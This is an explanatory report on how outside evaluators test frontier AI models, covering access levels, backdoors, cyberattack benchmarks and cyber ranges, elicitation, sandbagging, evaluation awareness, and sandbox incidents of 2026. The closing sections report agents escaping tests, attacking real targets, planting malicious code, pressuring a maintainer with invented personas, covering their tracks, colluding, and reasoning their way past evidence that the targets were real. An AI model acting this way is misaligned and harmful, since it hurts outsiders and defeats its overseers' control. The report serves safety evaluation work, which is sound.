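Developers can make up for some limits on an evaluation by giving the evaluator more access or information. If the launch date is fixed, output probabilities let the evaluator get a precise score from fewer samples, and good documentation saves it from working out the set-up by trial and error. A developer that doesn't want to reveal how it trained a model can offer deeper access to the model instead.

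More time or information cannot always make up for limited access to the model. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes the model drop its safeguards. If the phrase is four words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁴, or 10 million billion, possibilities. A black-box evaluator will not find it by guessing, even with much more time. Charnock and colleagues think that full access to the training data and the developer's specification would not help much either, but that an evaluator who can examine the model's internals has a better chance.

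Deeper access also takes time to use. An evaluator with three working days cannot read thousands of pages of internal transcripts, and fine-tuning a model well requires several attempts. A developer could therefore appear generous by offering a week of white-box access, even if the evaluator learns little more than it would have through an API. The evaluator usually knows better than the developer whether more time, deeper access or something else would help most.

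### What each stage requires

How much access an evaluator needs also depends on the conclusion it hopes to reach. Black-box access can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, since one verified success proves the point. To conclude that the capability is absent, an evaluator has to rule out every other explanation for the model's failures, and these call for different kinds of access:

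| Other explanation for a failure | Access that helps to rule it out |
|---|---|
| The model refused | A helpful-only version, with filters off |
| A tool broke, or the model misread the task | Raw reasoning and complete records of each run |
| The prompts or agent software were poor | The developer's own best set-up and results, and time to improve on them |
| The ability appears only after further training | Fine-tuning |
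| The model underperformed on purpose | Fine-tuning and activations |
| Bad luck | Enough time and a high enough usage limit for many runs |

For screening, the evaluator needs the system prompt, API access to a helpful-only version of the model, a way to switch off the filters, and a few days to run tests. Output probabilities are easy to add and useful because many screening tests are multiple-choice.

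In-depth elicitation can end in a finding that the capability is absent, so it needs most of the access in the table. AL2 provides all of that access except activations and the developer's full results. An evaluator who cannot fine-tune the model falls short of METR's standard of trying as hard as someone who had stolen the model would. Fine-tuning would matter less if the only threat were a member of the public using a chatbot. End-to-end tests mainly require high usage limits and time for long runs.

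To test the safeguards, the evaluator needs the exact set-up the public will get, and it works faster if it can also see how the filters respond. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

Apollo Research proposes parity as a general rule: outside evaluators should get whatever kinds of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need them. This rule would keep up with new methods without anyone having to revise a list. It should also take relatively little extra work, because the developer has already built the tools. But outsiders can only ask for equal treatment if they know what the insiders used, so the rule would have to require developers to tell them.

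### What the developer risks

The developer's most obvious worry is a leak. Researchers have worked out part of a commercial model's design from its output probabilities alone. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals learns how to do so, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only version to plan a real attack. Charnock and colleagues add the less obvious risk that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

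Giving evaluators a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, creates a risk of leaks. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of accidental exposure. An evaluator who uses a model only through an API never has the weights and so cannot leak them.

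Evaluators also take precautions against theft and careless talk. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Access also takes up staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, probably while the company is busy preparing the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person as the evaluator's contact and use standard terms to avoid negotiating each time. They think developers can manage both the security and staffing problems by borrowing methods from other industries. Their main evidence is that these methods exist elsewhere, so it is still uncertain how well they would work for white-box access to a leading model.

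### The RUSI matrix: from a risk to its controls

Hurel and colleagues give developers and evaluators a way to choose precautions to suit the type of access being granted. They wrote their report for a taskforce convened by RUSI, with support from Google, after consulting 39 experts. Its central matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each of seven security risks. The summary refers to six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows, partly because it separates training data from evaluation data.

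The "query and inference" row, which covers sending prompts and reading the results, shows how the matrix works. The controls come from a separate table in the same report.

| Risk | What could happen | Rating | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone trains an imitation on the model's answers | Medium | Usage limits; session logs; a duty to destroy data afterwards |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough to build a similar model | Low | A connection limited to the agreed task; review of query patterns |
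| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself | Not applicable | None needed |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone finds a way round the safeguards | High | A time limit for red teams; agreed rules for disclosing what they find |
| Accidental exposure | A weakness becomes public by mistake | Low | Security training; a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals the evaluator's login | Medium | Hardware security keys; a check on the evaluator's security before it gets access |
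| Access persistence | Access stays open after the work has ended | Medium | Logins that expire automatically; a checklist for closing accounts |

The matrix also has a column for "weaponisation", the use of the model to do real harm. Hurel and colleagues treat this as an outcome of the other risks and rate it as medium for queries. The controls include vetting evaluators and requiring them to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours.

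The only high rating in the row is for jailbreaks, which evaluators look for deliberately when they test safeguards. The developer cannot sensibly prevent this, so the controls mostly cover what happens after someone finds a jailbreak. Reviewing query patterns could expose an evaluator who was copying the model, but it would also show the developer the evaluator's private tests, which the developer could then train its next model to pass. The contract could address this by letting only security staff see the logs.

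The ratings are rough. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and many of their examples come from settings other than third-party testing. They rate write access to a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, as the most dangerous type of access overall. AL2 depends on fine-tuning, yet their table of controls has no row for model manipulation. The closest control is "sandboxed fine-tuning", listed under jailbreaks. As a simple precaution, the evaluator could fine-tune a separate copy of the model on the developer's servers, and the developer could delete that copy afterwards, so that no change could reach the public version.

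Hurel and colleagues adopt the labels AL1 to AL3 but define them differently. They put raw reasoning and system prompts in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. An evaluator whose contract promised only "AL1 access" might therefore not get the model's reasoning, so the contract should list each item the evaluator will receive.

### Secure ways of giving access

The simplest way to give deeper access safely is an API that exposes selected model internals. The evaluator can request activations or start a fine-tuning job while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can also log everything the evaluator does and issue accounts that expire automatically.

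For the most sensitive material, the evaluator can work on the developer's premises. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had given the METR team workspace and company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions, but the public has to trust them more because it cannot see all the evidence. In METR's November report, for example, Anthropic redacted evidence that it thought could speed up other developers, though METR could say which conclusions depended on that evidence.

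Privacy-preserving tools might reduce the need for this trust between developer and evaluator. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that hides data even from whoever runs the machine. The developer could load its model and the evaluator its questions, and both would see only the score, which would keep the model and the questions private. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model had produced a particular score while keeping the weights secret. The evaluator could then check that the developer had not substituted a different version.

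Neither tool is ready for routine use with the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say both probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, still required everyone involved to be online at the same time.

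## Measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks

Outside evaluators can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks more directly than any other dangerous capability, because they can build a harmless target and check whether the model broke into it. No equivalent test exists for biological weapons. Evaluators use three main kinds of cyberattack test.

| Test | What the model has to do | What success shows | What the test usually leaves out |
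|---|---|---|---|
| Short challenge | Exploit a planted weakness in a small target | The model has a particular skill | Planning, combining skills, defenders |
| Real software | Find or exploit a flaw in a program that people use | The skill works on real code | Reaching the program inside an organisation |
| Cyber range | Carry out a whole attack on a simulated network | The model can combine many steps over hours | Defenders who respond; the size and untidiness of a real company |

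### Short challenges

Most short challenges use the capture-the-flag format, in which the model must find hidden text. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 of them at four difficulty levels, according to The Decoder, and built the advanced ones with two security firms. The challenges cover skills such as breaking weak encryption and working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

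In early 2024 the best models could barely complete AISI's beginner tasks, and no model completed an expert one before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at the expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI gave each model about five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run.

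OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. Digital Today gives its score as 71.4%, from an AISI report of 30 April that put Mythos Preview at 68.6%. The 68.6% figure is the right one to compare with GPT-5.5's score because both come from the same report. The gap of under three points is too small to show which model is better. In under 11 minutes, GPT-5.5 also solved a task that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours.

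A short challenge is easier than a real attack in one important way, because the model can rely on there being a weakness to find. Somebody put it in the target and checked that it leads to the flag. A real attacker may spend days on a system with no usable weakness, and has to decide when to give up and look elsewhere.

### Flaws in real software

Attacking real software takes two abilities, finding a flaw and exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. Many tests measure only exploitation. In ExploitBench, for example, the model receives a description of a known flaw and has to build the attack. The American and British institutes used this test in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which describes it as measuring a model's ability to develop an exploit "given a vulnerability".

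Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges come closer to testing both. The model gets a goal and a piece of current, off-the-shelf software or hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the results for two OpenAI models by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
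| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra improved at every level except the highest. Below that level, the difficulty labels did not predict performance well, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Evaluators should check which tasks are actually hard before relying on a threshold such as "solves most hard tasks".

Astra found several flaws that were new to the software's makers. One, in the latest release of a widely used database program, let Astra run its own code on the server. Another was in a common web browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the layer that normally confines damage, so this flaw alone would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's browser. ExploitBench leaves such standard protections on, while ExploitGym, a similar test with 898 flaws, switches them off. Readers need to know which protections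 were on to judge how serious a success is.

A positive control is especially important when a model fails to break into real software, because there may have been no way in that anyone could have found in the time available.

### Whole attacks in a cyber range

A model that passes every short challenge could still fail to complete a long attack. To test this, AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

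Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The average distinguishes a model that nearly finishes from one that fails at the start, whereas both would have a pass rate of zero.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and the test therefore didn't measure its ability on the rest. Any test that chains steps together has this problem. One remedy would be to start some runs partway through, with the earlier steps already done.

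AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later snapshot) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The older checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two checkpoints on The Last Ones could be partly due to chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Changes like this between checkpoints are the reason to repeat tests on the final version.

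The conditions of all these attacks favoured the model. AISI told it to attack, put it inside the network, had no defenders watching, and did not penalise it for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" after gaining access to the network, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

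Irregular has a comparable test, CyScenarioBench, in which models must carry out long attacks from start to finish. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% and Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Mythos Preview's June 2026 successor, Mythos 5, scored 36.7%. In later tests by Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27% and GPT-6 Astra scored 59%. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios.

### Zero Energy and the missing defenders

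AISI's next range, Zero Energy, is harder and partly addresses the objection about weak defences. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its design. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps to imitate a firm that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on individual machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no account on it, and has to take control of the research section's Windows computers.

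GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

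AISI's technical report also lists conditions that made the range easier. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services directly, although the designers had intended them to break into the outward-facing machines first. AISI had to turn off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in a simulated network, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a modern company. However, the models might have done better with improved scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide.

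The biggest gap is that nobody was defending the network. The blocking software ran automatically, but no person or AI investigated its alerts. A security team would have had most of a day to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, and nearly two days to notice GPT-6 Astra's. In Irregular's short challenges on evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though GPT-6 Astra was far ahead on nearly everything else. If these challenges are a fair sample, evasion improved least between the two models, though it is the skill that matters most against an alert defender.

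Zero Energy is still strong evidence that a model can break into a well-designed network without a planted route. It is not yet known whether a model could do so while a competent security team was watching. AISI has said it plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Until it has them, an evaluator could record every alert a model sets off and ask experienced defenders when they would have stepped in. This would take much less work than staffing a defence for every run, but it would not show how the model adapts when defenders respond.

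### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was much better than earlier models at both finding and exploiting security flaws. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is less certain than the finding that both were ahead of trend.

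Epoch AI also explains why the sceptics saw no difference. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good. Others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them too. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false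 alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, and that its practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This conclusion is sensible, but settling the question would require giving an old model and a new one the same code and budget. Irregular used FrontierCyber to make roughly this comparison between two later models, and GPT-6 Astra found several flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

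### Elicitation, step by step

The score in any of these tests depends on how the evaluator sets up the model. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which government institutes from several countries examined how much the setup matters. In the cyber part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two open models, "Model E" and "Model F", on two public sets of short challenges, InterCode (79 fairly easy tasks) and Cybench (40 hard ones). The testers changed one setting at a time.

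Elicitation starts with giving the model tools, including at least a command line and a way to run its own programs. When the testers removed one of these, both models usually worked around the loss, and their success rates fell only a little. But without its Python tool, Model E used 13 times as many tokens on InterCode, and Model F used 120 times as many. Some of those successes would have been failures under a tight token limit.

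More elaborate instructions, another part of the scaffolding, did not help in the exercise. Model E's success rate on InterCode fell from 67.5% to about 62% with two prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with one of them. The overall statistical analysis found no significant effect of prompts, so the drops may be partly due to chance, but evaluators cannot assume that a longer prompt will work better.

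The model's own settings can also affect its score. One of them, temperature, controls how random the choice of each token is. As the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on InterCode, and its average score fell by about 39%. Model F hardly changed, perhaps because it had other settings that limited the randomness. (The exercise's list of key findings swaps the two models on this point.) Seah and colleagues recommend quickly trying several settings on a few tasks for each model before the full test.

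The evaluator also has to decide how many attempts to allow and how to count them. On 57% of the InterCode tasks for Model F and 49% for Model E, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each independent run, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that completes a range 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview first did, would have a 97% chance of completing it at least once in ten further attempts.

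AISI usually reports the average success rate over single runs, while OpenAI has reported some of its cyber tests as the chance of success within 12 or 16 attempts, so these results are not directly comparable. The appropriate measure depends on whether the attacker can keep retrying. Someone looking for flaws in their own copy of a program can try as often as they like, but an intruder in a monitored network may be caught after the first mistake.

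After each round, engineers read the failed runs, fix what went wrong on their side and try again. They should do this on practice tasks and keep the final tasks separate, or their set-up will suit only the tasks they tuned it on. This work can improve results quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports the security company Armadin's claim that its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise.

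### Plotting results against budget

Finally, evaluators choose how much computing the model may use. AISI ran leading models with a wide range of token limits and found that, on many tests, a single score leaves out most of the information about a model's ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its short cyber challenges only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

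A low token limit affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a person would need. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A low limit therefore stops a model from finishing the tasks that would show the most serious abilities.

The remedy is to plot the success rate against the token budget. An evaluator can get every point on the curve from one set of runs with a high limit. It records how many tokens each successful run used, then counts how many would have finished within each lower limit. Seah and colleagues drew their curves this way. The invented figures below, for two models that each attempt 50 tasks, show why plotting the curve matters.

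| Token limit per task | Model X solves | Model Y solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 20 |
| 5 million | 26 | 29 |
| 25 million | 32 | 30 |
| 125 million | 38 | 30 |

Model Y looks more capable with a limit of 5 million tokens, but with 125 million, Model X is well ahead and still gaining six tasks for each fivefold increase. Model X's score of 38 is therefore a lower bound, and evaluators should report that it can solve at least 76% of the tasks. Model Y's score has stopped rising, so more tokens alone would probably not help it, although better tools or scaffolding might still raise its score at every limit.

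Real models have often behaved like Model X. The AI Security Institute found that success on its cyber tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time it doubled the token budget. If each doubling adds 3 points, a further 15 points takes five doublings, or 32 times the budget, so an evaluator who stopped at 50 million tokens would need 1.6 billion.

The token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI uses its short challenges to estimate a time horizon like METR's, but for 80% reliability. For the leading models, the horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so the gap between them widens with the budget. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

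The joint exercise seems to contradict this. Its models gained almost nothing when the limit rose from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, and most of their successes came before 1 million. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the budget did not help because the model used much of it repeating itself. The results probably differ because these models were weaker and could not use the extra tokens. The slope of the curve is therefore a better guide to whether the budget is too small than the number of runs that hit the limit.

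Seah and colleagues advise choosing a limit by first testing a comparable model, which makes sense if that model is about as capable as the new one. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run in Zero Energy, which suggests that a limit that was generous for last year's model could be far too low for this year's. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the limit rises. In the meantime, an evaluator can keep raising the limit until performance levels off or the money runs out, and report which happened.

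### Tests that models have outgrown

Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, the test can no longer show how capable it is, or whether the next model is better. The longest of AISI's short challenges takes a human expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every run, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this low limit partly so that it can still compare models, because without it success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI knows that the limit makes its time horizon estimates too low.

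New tests also quickly become too easy for the best models. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench among the newer benchmarks that could still tell the best models apart. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it by September.

AISI has repeatedly responded by building harder tests, but it is cheaper to measure effort as well as success. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy on every completed run, but the newer one needed well under half the time and money, which matters to an attacker with a limited budget. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, told Axios in July that the next benchmarks should measure the effort or cost of longer attacks. He also thought that evaluators were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. The Zero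 Energy results came later and brought evaluators closer to measuring this, but they still cannot fully do so.

### Leaked answers, broken tasks and scoring errors

A model may do well on a challenge because it has already seen the answer. Cybench takes its tasks from past competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions, which can end up in a model's training data. Benchmarks of old software flaws have the same problem, because the fixes are public and show where each flaw was. Answers can also leak during the test, as they did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

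Evaluators can prevent most memorized answers by writing private tasks or using vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ends. They can also change the hidden text that a model must find in an old challenge, and then check whether it submits the original text from memory. After any surprising success, evaluators should read the record of the run to confirm that the model solved the task itself.

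Broken tasks, unlike leaked answers, make a model look less capable than it is. In one InterCode task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's. A more capable model might have worked around many of these faults, so they did not cause all of those failures, but they probably lowered the scores.

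Some benchmarks include tasks that cannot be solved. ExploitGym's designers estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the attack that the test demands, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. On that scale, a raw score of 50% becomes about 77%. Before relying on a test, an evaluator should have a person or a reference program solve each task in the same environment. The evaluator should also decide in advance when to exclude a faulty task, so that it cannot drop tasks because their results are inconvenient.

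Scoring can go wrong even when the task works. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old flaws, the model has to crash a program through a particular flaw. Epoch AI suspects that the instructions do not make this clear enough, so a model that crashes the program in some other way fails even though it did something at least as impressive. Where the outcome is harder to check, evaluators sometimes ask another language model to judge it. In part of the joint exercise on fraud and data leaks, two such judges disagreed with human reviewers on 22% and 27% of the Farsi cases. An automatic check of the outcome is usually safer, and people can review a sample of the cases that cannot be checked that way.

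### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

The problems described so far come from the test, and careful engineering can fix most of them. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to fix because the result looks like a lack of ability. There is little evidence of it in cyber tests. GPT-6 Astra mostly hid its underperformance from OpenAI's monitor, but OpenAI had told it to.

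AISI found that newer models do worse than older ones on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test, so a few failures on tasks a predecessor could do are normal and don't by themselves suggest that a model is hiding its ability. Giving up early is not a reliable sign either. Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, in one case after writing that the challenge was probably too hard for it. It would be more suspicious if a model did well on harmless programming tasks but unusually badly on attack tasks that need the same skills. An evaluator who saw this could read the model's reasoning and use fine-tuning to check for a latent ability.

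A model has more reason to hold back if it recognises the test. Cyber tests are easy to recognise because they include features that are rare in real networks, such as a hidden flag or a company with no employees. But a model that believes nothing real is at stake may also attack more readily than it would outside the test, and its score would then be a better guide to its ability than to its behaviour.

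Outside evaluators have published few measurements of evaluation awareness. The clearest comes from Apollo Research's experiment with OpenAI's o3, in which removing thoughts about being tested nearly doubled the model's rate of covert actions. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on cyber ability. In the joint exercise, reviewers of the tests on fraud and data leaks often saw agents identify their environment as a "simulation", but gave no rate. OpenAI measures "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it is being graded or monitored, but only when the model writes it down, so the measure would miss unspoken awareness of the kind Anthropic detected in Mythos Preview.

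An evaluator can at least measure how much recognizing a test affects a model's score by giving it the same task twice, once with the usual signs of a test and once in a setting that looks real. If the model does much better in the realistic version, the ordinary score understates its ability. Tests on real software and in larger, untidier networks should also help. But realism makes mistakes more serious, because a model that cannot tell a simulated company from a real one may not notice when it has left the simulation. The AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026 happened while it was comparing a new cyber range with an older one, over 122 runs with seven models.

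## Keeping the tests from causing harm

To measure the most a model can do in a cyberattack, evaluators give it what a capable attacker would have: working tools, many hours, often an internet connection, and no safety filters. An agent with all of these can also attack real people, so evaluators run it in a sandbox, which *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), defines as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI. But a real attacker might use whatever the sandbox blocks, so a safer test may also understate the danger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had gone after real targets.

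### The AISI incident of July 2026

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two cyber ranges, it ran each agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept the agent away from the rest of AISI's systems. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters. Both choices were common practice in testing leading models.

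On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped all related tests and isolated the machines.

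The response was quick, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI did not monitor the evaluation in real time. AISI might have taken longer to notice if the agent had not used Tor.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
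|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get its malicious code into the open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. Agents also cooperated with each other. One publicly offered to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

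The most serious attempts failed. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though a few actions had a limited effect. It also admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

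Access to the open internet also made the measurement less reliable. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, but the runs were not independent because some agents built on what earlier ones had left online. The 21% is therefore a shaky estimate even for the same model in the same set-up.

### Causes and unknowns

According to AISI, the agents did all this to solve the challenge they had been set. Several factors made them more likely to go out of bounds. In a number of runs, for example, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

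Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models already trained to behave well. It had also judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Internet access was the most important cause for outsiders, because an agent without it could not have reached them, whatever it was trying to do.

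AISI could not say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, since it had seen only a few cases under unusual conditions. It was also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

### Escapes, open doors and permission

OpenAI's most serious incident came first. On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its systems and halted its cyber tests. The next day it connected the activity to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment by working around technical controls. The incident became public on 21 July, and AISI's agents still had open internet access four days later.

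OpenAI also disclosed an incident in a test run by Irregular. According to Hexnode, a software vendor, a configuration error gave the model internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise, and the model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular paused its evaluations and notified those affected.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in exercises built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

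The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, the same model that caused most of the trouble at AISI. The model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. It then used a login leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. AISI's agents had tried something similar and failed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents, in which internet access was open by accident, from AISI's, in which it was open on purpose. The remedies differ. A stronger sandbox might have held OpenAI's agents. Anthropic and Irregular needed someone to check that the connection was closed. AISI needed to make a different decision about internet access, since its agents never tried to break out of the sandbox.

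Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether the developers' incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful products. AISI has no model to sell, so that explanation is hard to believe in its case.

These incidents can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (complete records of runs) and missed a set from runs that also had internet access. It found the January incident with Opus 4.6 only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other case as serious.

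### Whether the agents thought it was real

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, saying Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic had decided that it should not have relied on Claude's writing to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

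Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. Without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue.

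AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in simulated copies of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

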